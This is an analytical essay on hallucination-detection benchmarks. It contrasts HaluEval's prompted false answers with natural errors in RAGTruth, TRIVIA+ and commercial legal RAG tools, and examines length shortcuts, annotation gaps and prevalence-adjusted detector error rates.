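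False answers should contain more words that don't occur in the passage than reference answers do, because ChatGPT was allowed to invent facts. This cue is less clear-cut than the others, since a detector that used it would be crudely checking the answer against the passage, which is its job. "Highway 70" is wrong partly because the passage never mentions a Highway 70. But the cue is misleading when a correct answer paraphrases the passage or a false one recombines the passage's own words.

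Li and colleagues assign 8,330 of the 10,000 false dialogue responses to a single pattern, in which ChatGPT replaces a person or thing with a very similar one. Their counts have the problems noted earlier, but a detector tuned to swapped names would clearly have an advantage on the dialogue items. Their prompt to the judges also describes the patterns ChatGPT followed when writing the false items, whereas in ordinary use nobody can tell a judge beforehand which kinds of mistake to expect.

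### Classifiers that see only part of the problem

Researchers had already found this problem in natural language inference, where a system decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers had written many of the hypotheses, one to fit each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" or "no", so the classifier could recognize contradictions without seeing the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets and, on several of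 them, did better than always choosing the most common label.

HaluEval is closely similar, because in both cases a writer was given a label and wrote a text to fit it. In HaluEval, the label can also be inferred from who wrote the text.

Surface cues can also reveal the label when people write all the texts. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in its original multiple-choice form exactly one option was correct. TurnTrout showed that a program could often find the correct option without seeing the question. For instance, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. Combining this rule with a search for the odd one out would in theory give 79.6% accuracy on the 256 questions examined. The version TurnTrout built got 66.6%, while random guessing gets 22.4%.

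*Judging by the Cover* tests how well an audit classifier can identify correct answers from the answer text alone, in hallucination benchmarks and other datasets. The classifier's AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.715 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes the HaluEval result to answer length. In MedHallu, some cue evidently remained despite the benchmark's length rule and its feedback on artificial wording. That cue may well be a difference in style between the generating model and the source dataset, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

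As a remedy, the same project proposes removing the pairs that most help the classifier, retraining it, and repeating until its AUROC falls to a chosen level. On TruthfulQA, a threshold of 0.53 left 476 of 790 pairs. The procedure doesn't require knowing how the dataset was made, but it can only remove cues that the audit classifier can find.

### The TF-IDF baseline

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a text-similarity baseline with an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, and conclude that any detector with a similar score is picking up phrasing and not hallucination. Their baseline uses TF-IDF, which turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word's number is higher if the word is frequent in that text and rare in the collection as a whole. The cosine of two such lists is 1 if the texts have the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. The formula is

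$$s=\cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the false answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. For "Labour Party" and "Conservative", $s$ is 0. For "U.S. Highway 70" and "U.S. Highway 60" it is well above 0 because they share two of their three words.

This formula gives one number per pair, but AUROC requires a number for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the same $s$, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. If the baseline instead scored each answer by its similarity to the reference, every true answer would get a perfect 1, because it is the reference, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on almost any dataset of such pairs. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so neither method can be quite what they used. They also say that the baseline is at chance on the two benchmarks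 they class as freely generated, but their results table gives 0.77 for one of these, HaluBench, and no value for the other.

Even with these details settled, the baseline couldn't show that HaluEval contains a shortcut. A deployed detector never sees the reference answer, and if it did, detection would mostly consist of comparing the model's answer with the reference. A false answer will usually differ in wording from the reference, whether a model was told to write it or produced it by mistake. At most, the 0.98 shows that HaluEval's false answers are easy to tell from its true ones when the true ones are available.

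Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the high scores to HaluEval putting the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. This may be true of their own set-up, but in the main test by Li and colleagues, the judge saw one answer at a time. The length cutoff and the audit classifier are better evidence of a shortcut because they use only the answer a detector would have to judge.

### The embedding plot

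Chen and colleagues ran examples from HaluEval, RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, through DeBERTa, a language model trained on inference data, and plotted its internal representations in two dimensions. HaluEval's false answers form a group separate from the true ones. The hallucinated and correct answers overlap in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations are natural.

Chen and colleagues made the plots with a supervised version of UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while keeping similar points close together where possible. The supervised version also uses the labels to pull points with the same label together, which can separate the examples used for fitting into groups that the data hardly supports. They avoided this problem by fitting on training examples and plotting different ones, so the separation in HaluEval does carry over to new answers.

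The contrast with natural errors is harder to interpret. By their count, HaluEval's question-answering part has about 20,000 examples, TRIVIA+ has 3,224 and the corresponding part of RAGTruth has 989. A method that learns from labels will find a boundary more easily with twenty times as many examples. The plot also doesn't show what separates the groups. Length and style are likely causes, but DeBERTa had been trained to recognize contradictions, so if it received the passage along with the answer, some of the separation could come from answers contradicting the passage.

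### Length also predicts natural errors

One could defend HaluEval by arguing that false answers really are longer in practice, so a detector can legitimately use length. *The Illusion of Progress* provides good evidence that they are longer. Llama and Mistral answered questions from three datasets after seeing a few short examples, and answer length alone predicted whether an answer was wrong, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. For Mistral, length averaged 0.693, practically the same as EigenScore, a far more elaborate detector that measures how much a model's internal representations vary across repeated answers.

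Longer natural outputs may contain more errors because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a $1-0.97^{10}$, or 26%, chance of containing at least one error. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, is consistent with this. Length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models, and 97.3% of the longest fifth of outputs contained a hallucination. However, the shortest fifth had a higher rate (59.1%) than the next fifth (34.6%), largely because one model's short outputs were often wrong.

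Length predicts errors in *The Illusion of Progress* partly because the paper counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal like "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer like "Paris". Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one dataset, roughly a quarter of the responses counted as wrong, based on the paper's accuracy figures. But refusals can't explain all of the effect, since the highest AUROC for length, 0.729, came from Mistral on trivia questions, where it refused only 11 of 3,842.

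So length is a real sign of error, but a much weaker one than in HaluEval, where the audit classifier that relied mainly on length reached 0.973. How useful it is also depends on what users ask for. When *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers as brief as possible, correct ones averaged 29.5 characters and incorrect ones 65.7. With no instruction about length, the averages were 104.2 and 140.7. When the prompt asked for detailed answers, they were 196.9 and 197.1. Half of the detailed answers fell in a narrow range, about 180 to 213 characters, so a limit on output length may have cut them off and hidden a difference. Either way, a cutoff of 27 characters would be useless for an assistant that replies in paragraphs, because it would flag every answer.

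### Whether a detector uses the cue

A shortcut in a benchmark inflates a detector's score only if the detector uses it. A classifier trained on HaluEval's labels can easily learn to label long answers false, so the nearly perfect scores of fine-tuned detectors there are suspicious. A zero-shot LLM judge receives instructions but no labelled examples, so it hasn't been trained to do this. Chen and colleagues instructed their judge to check every part of the answer against the article and didn't mention length. Its accuracy on HaluEval was 81.5%, lower than that of the 27-character cutoff, so it can't have been fully using length. Length may still have affected its judgments a little, for example because longer answers contain more to object to.

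Other detectors do not benefit from these cues at all. Of the 22 methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on HaluEval, 15 had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58. Some of these involved training on labelled data, and it is odd that they did so much worse than counting characters, so the result may partly reflect how the tests were run. Still, not every detector picks up a cue that is easy to find. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* likewise reports that models in 2021 and 2022 did not seem to be exploiting TruthfulQA's shortcuts to any significant extent. It adds that newer models or other prompts might, and introduces a version with two options that are similar in length and format where possible.

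Labelled examples in a prompt could also introduce the cue. The judge prompt by Li and colleagues, for example, labels "U.S. Highway 60" as correct and the 22-word reply about canals as hallucinated. A capable model might infer that short answers are fine and long ones are not. Chen and colleagues found little sign of this, as their judge scored 81.4% with three examples and 81.5% with none. But the judge had previously got those examples wrong, so they may not have shown the usual pattern of short correct answers and long hallucinated ones.

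Answer length can also help detectors that were not trained on labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63. These scores rise with length whether or not the answer is wrong, so such detectors can perform better on a benchmark where false answers are longer, even if nobody designed them to use length.

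Comparing answers of similar length can show whether a detector relies on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs into four equal groups by length and calculated AUROC within each. A detector that relied only on length would score close to 0.5 in a narrow group. An LLM judge scored between 0.89 and 0.97, and the paper's own detector between 0.96 and 0.98. Lengths in the longest group still varied widely, from 174 to 854 characters, but the other three groups were narrow. The judge's mistakes correlated with length at 0.17, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in them.

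## How retrieval-augmented systems go wrong in use

All of HaluEval's false answers come from one step, in which ChatGPT is instructed to write them. In a RAG system, an error can come from the documents, the search, the language model or the citations, and the answer may look much the same in each case.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, a paper on checking answers against retrieved text, illustrate this with a subscription service. A user asks for the rules of the free trial, and the model receives four facts:

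- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

Two of the answer's five claims, that the policy applies to all users and that verification is not required, contradict the second fact. The length it gives for the trial is correct. So is the claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, although a checker has to combine three of the four facts to confirm it. The last claim, that the trial includes priority email support, is unsupported because none of the facts mention it.

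### Errors that begin in the search

In that example, the search returned the text the model needed. If the seven-day extension appeared only in a separate document on promotions, and the search missed that document, the model could mention the extension only by guessing. The search might also return last year's policy, with a 30-day trial, alongside this year's, with nothing in the text to show which is current. Or it could rank the rules for a paid plan highly because they share most of their vocabulary with the rules for the trial.

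Similar wording is a particularly poor guide to relevance in law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, points out that a passage on the right subject may come from the wrong court or period, or may state a general rule where an exception applies. In one of its examples, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current and linked to a real decision that no court had overturned. But that decision described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A model could summarize the linked decision perfectly and still misstate the current law.

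A passage can also be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in, with a passage that says he lives in Paris. "France" is a sensible guess, but the passage does not establish it, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the question would be practically settled.

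### Errors that begin in the writing

A model given the right passages may still fill gaps from memory. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a restaurant's record lists takeout and the model wrote that customers can enjoy "takeout and delivery options". Many restaurants that offer takeout also deliver, so the addition is plausible and may be true.

A model may also merge separate facts. In another example, the source says that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman did not meet the surviving members of a band again until a premiere in 2006. The summary says that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere together. The source contains every name and date in the summary but does not mention a reconciliation.

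Simplifying a passage can also cause errors. In an example from *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, the passage says that nitrogen-fixing bacteria form nodules on the roots of leguminous plants. The answer, written for a lay reader, says they live on the roots of "plants like corn and wheat", which are not legumes. The model evidently replaced "leguminous plants" with more familiar crops.

A model may depart from text in its prompt because a familiar association overrides it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. A model might be told, for instance, that a physicist did not formulate special relativity and still choose Einstein over Fermi. When they had to answer with only a name, eight model configurations were wrong on between 2.5% and 37.2%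 of 2,925 questions. Models made many of these errors despite answering the relevant factual questions correctly when asked separately, so ignorance cannot explain all of them.

Hu and colleagues also derive that the odds of the familiar wrong answer grow with how much more often its associations occurred in training than the correct answer's. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the model's preference between the two answers, but a RAG system supplies passages precisely to shift it. The result therefore describes what happens once a model has disregarded the passages, and doesn't predict how often that happens. Their tests also used no retrieved documents, so the error rates don't carry over to RAG.

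A model can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded". Their example is an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. This answer would pass both a check that the cited case exists and a check that the statement is true.

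Several of these errors can occur together. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, which the search may have found because the name "Luther" appears in both. The answer credited the case to Wilgarten, then implied that a Judge Ellis had written the decision, which was actually written by a Judge Brinkema. The user's false premise, a poor search result and a misreading of the case all contributed.

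### Faithful answers to bad documents

If the search returns only last year's policy and the model reports that policy's 30-day trial, the answer is faithful to the retrieved text but wrong. The model has made no generation error, so a detector that compares the answer with that text should pass it, and the benchmark will count that as a success. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own detector and add that it may flag a true statement when the retrieved text is incomplete.

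Whether an answer counts as an error depends on what it is checked against. Magesh and colleagues judged answers against current law, so an answer that gave an outdated abortion standard counted as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues judged answers against the supplied text, so the same answer could have passed if that text described the old standard. Joren and colleagues compared answers with reference answers and found that the retrieved source sometimes disagreed with the reference. In those cases, a model that repeated the source was marked wrong.

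RAGTruth uses natural hallucinations instead of prompted ones, but its labels also treat the supplied text as correct, so switching to natural hallucinations would not solve the problem of outdated documents.

### Does missing information cause the errors?

Joren and colleagues tried to distinguish errors caused by poor context from errors in using good context. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer to the question. The answer need not be true, and one can apply the definition without knowing the reference answer. To label many examples, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

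They then tested models on questions from three datasets, including Musique, whose questions each require two to four linked facts. By the automatic labels, 55.4% of the Musique questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own passages. Even with sufficient context, models gave wrong answers that better search alone would not have prevented, and they usually did so more often than they declined to answer.

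Some of the errors came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. A question in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* shows how this can happen. It asks for the yearly interest on debt that a company redeemed early. The company's filing gives the amount, \$329,897 thousand, and the rate, 6.2%, so the interest is about \$20,454 thousand a year. The filing also mentions an expense of \$7,282 thousand from the early redemption. A model that copied that number would be wrong, even though the figure appears in the source.

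Adding documents also made models less willing to decline. Joren and colleagues report these rates:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Retrieval is partly meant to reduce refusals, since a model with the right passage should answer. But the models also answered many questions when the passages were insufficient, and were often wrong. Training models on examples where the answer was "I don't know" did not fix this. In many cases the trained models gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

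Comparing answers with and without documents isolates the effect of adding context, because the questions stay the same. Comparing answers with sufficient and insufficient context gives weaker evidence about cause, because Joren and colleagues sorted existing questions into two groups, so the questions differ. Questions that need several linked facts, for example, are probably both harder to answer and harder to find passages for. A cleaner test would take questions that have sufficient context, remove the decisive passage, and ask them again.

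Leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, and sometimes they had a good chance of guessing it, as with a yes-or-no question about whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year. Under a strict faithfulness label, many of these correct answers would count as hallucinated. HaluEval has no comparable cases, because every question in it comes with a right answer and declining is never the best response.

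### How RAGTruth collected natural errors

RAGTruth is the best-known collection of errors that models made while answering from supplied text. Niu and colleagues gave six models the same 2,965 inputs, which produced 17,790 responses. There were three tasks:

- **Question answering.** The inputs were 989 questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches, each with three passages.
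- **Data-to-text writing.** The models wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from structured records and up to three customer reviews.
- **News summarization.** The models summarized 943 articles, some from CNN/Daily Mail and some more recent.

The instructions are nearly the reverse of HaluEval's. For question answering, the models had to rely strictly on the passages and decline with a set sentence if the passages were not enough. For the business overviews, they were told not to make up information.

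Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked the exact words that were wrong. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The first two annotators' agreement was 91.8% on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% on which words were wrong.

They sorted the errors into four categories:

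| Category | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | Finding a table is a hassle because the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident unsupported addition | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle unsupported addition | The recipe says to stir in onions | It says to stir in cooked onions |

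The line between evident and subtle is not always convincing. In another example of a subtle addition, a review praises a bar's happy hour and the output adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Those invented hours seem at least as evident as the invented delivery. The distinction between conflicts and additions is clearer, and additions were much more common, especially in question answering.

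Niu and colleagues count information missing from the retrieved text as a hallucination even if it may be true, because many RAG applications forbid unsupported facts. They mark these cases separately so that users can exclude them. In question answering, such additions make up 846 of the 2,927 marked errors, or 29%. A company that objects only to false statements would therefore find a noticeably lower error rate in the same data than one that requires support for every statement.

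### How often the models made errors

The table below turns the published counts into the share of responses with at least one marked error.

| Model | Question answering | Business overviews | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
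| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| All models | 29.1% | 68.6% | 29.8% | 43.1% |

(For GPT-4 on question answering, Niu and colleagues print 48 responses with errors, but their totals for the model and for the task both imply 42, which is the number used here.)

The overall 43.1% is a poor guide to any particular system. The business overviews raise it a great deal. Some fields in their records are empty, and models often treat an empty field as "no", which the annotators counted as an unsupported addition. These cases account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked errors on this task, but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without them, GPT-4 has fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5, although it looks slightly worse in the table.

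The older open models also wrote most of the RAGTruth responses that contain errors. The two OpenAI models wrote a third of all responses but only 807 of the 7,664 with errors, or about 11%. A detector's recall on RAGTruth therefore mostly reflects how well it catches mistakes by Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, both released in 2023. These errors are natural, but a team whose assistant runs on a 2026 model has a different source of errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raises the same concern about earlier datasets of summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, since newer models may make subtler errors.

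Longer responses generally contained more errors, consistent with the earlier evidence on length. Summaries of the longest third of news articles averaged 0.44 marked errors, compared with 0.29 for the shortest third, but source length made almost no difference in the other two tasks. Errors also tended to come late in answers and summaries, where someone who reads only the beginning would miss them.

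### Later counts found many more errors

Yu and colleagues describe two rechecks of RAGTruth that found many errors its first annotators had missed. The first, RAGTruth++ (2025), covers 408 question-answering and summarization responses. Two annotators reviewed each response independently, and the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865.

This tenfold increase probably doesn't apply to the whole collection. The original annotators marked an average of 0.43 errors per response in those two tasks, but only 0.21 in the 408 responses that were rechecked. Because the rechecked responses started with an unusually low count, the same number of newly found errors produces a larger multiple.

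The second effort, by Yu and colleagues themselves, covers 2,675 responses from all three tasks. A language model judged every response, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 on which it disagreed with the original labels. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated, including 676 that had no marked error before. If the researchers removed few of the old labels, the share of hallucinated responses rose from roughly 37% to 62%.

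They sorted the 3,540 newly marked errors by type, with about 10% left over:

| Type | Share | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 38.6% | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is a common route for people joining a terrorist group there |
| Wrong number or logic | 25.4% | 100 people fell ill: 95 passengers and 5 crew | 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill |
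| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | A fraternity would have to establish financial damages | It cannot demonstrate financial harm |
| Memory overrides the source | 8.1% | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The first annotators clearly missed the errors about the passengers and the plaintiff's name. The sentence about Turkey is less clear, since someone might reasonably accept it as a loose paraphrase. Some of the increase therefore reflects a stricter standard. The method could also have missed errors, because the researchers did not systematically review responses on which the language model agreed with the old labels. They checked 70 of these and found over 98% accuracy, which suggests few errors remain, at least by their own standard.

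This is a serious complication for anyone who treats natural errors as the benchmark to trust. If annotators labeled the response as fine, a detector that correctly flags "100 passengers" loses points. HaluEval's labels can be wrong too, but annotators of natural responses also have to find the errors.

### What happens in a real product

RAGTruth studied models in a research setting, whereas Magesh and colleagues tested products that lawyers were paying for and whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. They wrote or adapted most of their 202 questions and took 40 unchanged from existing legal tests. They registered the questions publicly in advance to avoid choosing them after seeing which ones failed. They then pasted each question into the products and checked the answers and citations by hand.

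In a study of AI legal research tools, an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no citations for its main claims. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 42%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

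A product can lower its hallucination rate by declining more often, so it helps to look only at complete answers. Lexis+ AI gave about 17 hallucinated answers for every 65 accurate ones, so roughly one in five of its complete answers was hallucinated. For Westlaw's tool, the share was about 44%. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on 18% of questions in the study's first version. If its overall hallucination rate was about 17%, similar to that of Lexis+ AI, nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

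LawNext also reports a fair criticism of that first version. It compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of practical guides. The published study added Westlaw's general tool, which made the comparison more even. That tool hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI, so adding it did not help the vendor.

These rates still differ from those a lawyer would see in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the questions to probe known weaknesses as well as to represent real research. For example, 22 of the 202 questions rest on a false premise. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of stealing sunlight from solar panels. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% also has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the products have probably changed since the test.

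The study's great advantage is that it could count errors from every stage, because the search was live and the researchers judged the final answer. Its weakness is that the products are closed, so someone using the chat window can see an answer and its links but not necessarily everything the search returned. This often makes it hard to tell whether the search or the model was at fault.

### A prompted error and a natural one compared

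The political party item from HaluEval and an item from RAGTruth show how different the two kinds of test material can be. In the RAGTruth item, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. One passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy to get good pictures, but says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an evident conflict.

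| | HaluEval: "Labour Party" | RAGTruth: ultrasound timing |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the true and false text | The true answer came from an existing dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the false one | One model wrote the whole response, including the error |
| The writer's aim | To write a plausible false answer | To answer strictly from the passages |
| Size of the error | The whole answer, two words | Eleven words within a longer response |
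| Typical context length in that part of the benchmark | 321 characters | About 1,200 characters |
| Claims in the answer | One | Several |
| Does the evidence settle it? | Yes, if the passage names the party | Arguably |

The context lengths are medians from Chen and colleagues. Question-answering responses in RAGTruth average 119 words, so an eleven-word error would take up about 9% of a typical response. A judge that assesses the response as a whole could easily pass it, because most of it is correct. The answer "Labour Party" contains no correct text that could hide the error.

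The last row of the table matters at least as much. Any careful reader would reject the answer that a Conservative Party member belonged to Labour. But the ultrasound passage says that scans are "best performed" between 20 and 32 weeks, and the response blurs the difference between good pictures and the best ones. Whether this deserves the same label as naming the wrong party is a matter of judgment. Such judgments can be hard even for trained annotators. When Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, their annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

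One pair of examples can exaggerate the contrast between natural errors and HaluEval's, because some natural errors are simple swaps that HaluEval's instructions could well have produced, such as "John Doe" for "Joe Doe", an airlift for a journey by road, or corn and wheat for legumes. In the recount by Yu and colleagues, wrong numbers or logic and interference from memory made up about a third of the newly found errors, and many of these probably resemble swaps. Generalizations and inferences stated as fact made up 56%. HaluEval's instructions nominally cover some of these, since they ask for answers that are too general or do not follow from the passage, but an answer of a few words has little room to turn a cautious argument into a firm conclusion.

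RAGTruth also falls short of a deployed system because its question-answering passages came from an existing dataset and its other two tasks involve no search. Chen and colleagues likewise took the reference material for TRIVIA+ from existing datasets. Such collections can still contain poor passages, but nobody can tell from them how often a particular company's search would miss the right manual or return an old one, because that depends on the company's documents and on what its staff ask.

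## How detector scores change from prompted to natural errors

Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request, and on two sets of natural errors. One was the question-answering part of RAGTruth and the other was their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which people labeled. Three of the detectors got these F1 scores:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
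|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 |

All three detectors had lower F1 scores on natural errors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prompted hallucinations are easier to detect. But F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with less than a fifth of the RAGTruth answers in this test. That difference explains the judge's whole drop from HaluEval to RAGTruth, but the other two detectors did worse on RAGTruth even after accounting for it.

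The fine-tuned detector is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023, further trained on labeled answers. Chen and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark, so its RAGTruth score comes from a model trained on other RAGTruth answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a detector trained on HaluEval would detect natural errors.

The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a fixed prompt with no examples. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question three more times and measures how much the new answers contradict the one being tested. In the table, the new answers come from a model listed in the paper as GPT-4-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini. Both models date from 2024. A current judge would probably score higher on all three benchmarks, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

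### Correcting for prevalence

Chen and colleagues don't list false positive rates, but anyone can calculate them from the published precision $P$, recall $R$ and accuracy $A$. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence. Missed hallucinations make up $\pi(1-R)$ of all answers. Each hallucination caught comes with $(1-P)/P$ false alarms on average, so false alarms make up $\pi R(1-P)/P$. Together these are all of the detector's mistakes, which gives

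$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\frac{R(1-P)}{P}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

On RAGTruth, the judge had a recall of 0.856, a precision of 0.482 and an accuracy of 0.806. Here $R(1-P)/P$ is 0.920, so $\pi$ is $0.194/(0.144+0.920)$, or 18%. The false positive rate is $0.920\times0.182/0.818$, or about 21%.

This 18% is right for the test set of RAGTruth's question-answering part, though Chen and colleagues give a much higher 29.1% for the part as a whole. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated words, counts 5,934 responses in that part, 900 of them for testing. HaluBench's copy of the 900 contains 160 hallucinated responses, or 17.8%. For the overall rate to be 29.1%, about 31% of the remaining responses must be hallucinated. The formula also gives 35% for TRIVIA+, which matches the published figure.

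The same calculation for all three detectors gives these true and false positive rates:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 99% / 0.1% | 70% / 9% | 77% / 30% |
| LLM judge | 87% / 24% | 86% / 21% | 82% / 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 85% / 10% | 94% / 77% | 84% / 47% |

The judge performs almost identically on HaluEval and RAGTruth. With its HaluEval error rates and a prevalence of 18%, its F1 would be 0.59, slightly lower than the 0.617 it scored on RAGTruth. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, was 0.815 on HaluEval and 0.825 on RAGTruth. It did somewhat worse on TRIVIA+, with an AUROC of 0.766.

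Prevalence explains almost none of the fine-tuned model's decline. If its error rates had stayed the same as on HaluEval, its F1 at 18% prevalence would still be 0.99. On RAGTruth it missed 30% of the hallucinations, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.871. That was still the highest AUROC of any detector on RAGTruth, so a team that chose the model for its HaluEval score would have made a reasonable choice but greatly overestimated its advantage. Its AUROC lead over the judge was 0.18 on HaluEval, 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.01 on TRIVIA+.

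SelfCheckGPT's performance fell the most. On RAGTruth it flagged 77% of the correct answers, and its F1 was 0.342, only slightly above the 0.30 that flagging every answer would get. Its true positive rate rose from 85% to 94%, but this isn't an improvement, because Chen and colleagues set the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model to maximize F1 on the test answers. When a detector ranks answers poorly and hallucinations are rare, F1 is highest at a threshold that flags nearly everything. AUROC avoids this problem, and SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.908 to 0.584.

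The most likely reason is that the answers differ in form. A HaluEval answer usually makes one claim, and three new answers to the same question will mostly agree with or contradict it. A RAGTruth answer averages 119 words. Three other answers may leave out some of its correct details, and SelfCheckGPT could treat those details as inconsistencies. If so, SelfCheckGPT would also do badly on long answers with prompted errors.

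Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds on the test answers also makes the F1 scores of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model somewhat optimistic. This does not affect the judge's score, because the judge answers yes or no without a threshold.

### What the rates imply for a deployed system

Suppose the company's assistant hallucinates in 1.7% of its answers, the same as the share of peer reviews with errors in *HalluPeer*. If the judge had the same detection and false alarm rates as on HaluEval, then in 1,000 answers it would catch about 15 of the 17 hallucinated ones and also flag about 238 correct ones. Its precision would be 6%, compared with 78% on HaluEval. With its RAGTruth rates, the precision would be 7%, so it makes little difference for this detector which benchmark the team takes the rates from, but the team would be wrong to take the precision directly from either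 one.

At the same prevalence, the fine-tuned model's HaluEval rates imply a precision of about 95%, while its RAGTruth rates imply about 12%. Even after correcting the HaluEval figures for prevalence, a team would expect about one false alarm in twenty flags but might get seventeen or eighteen.

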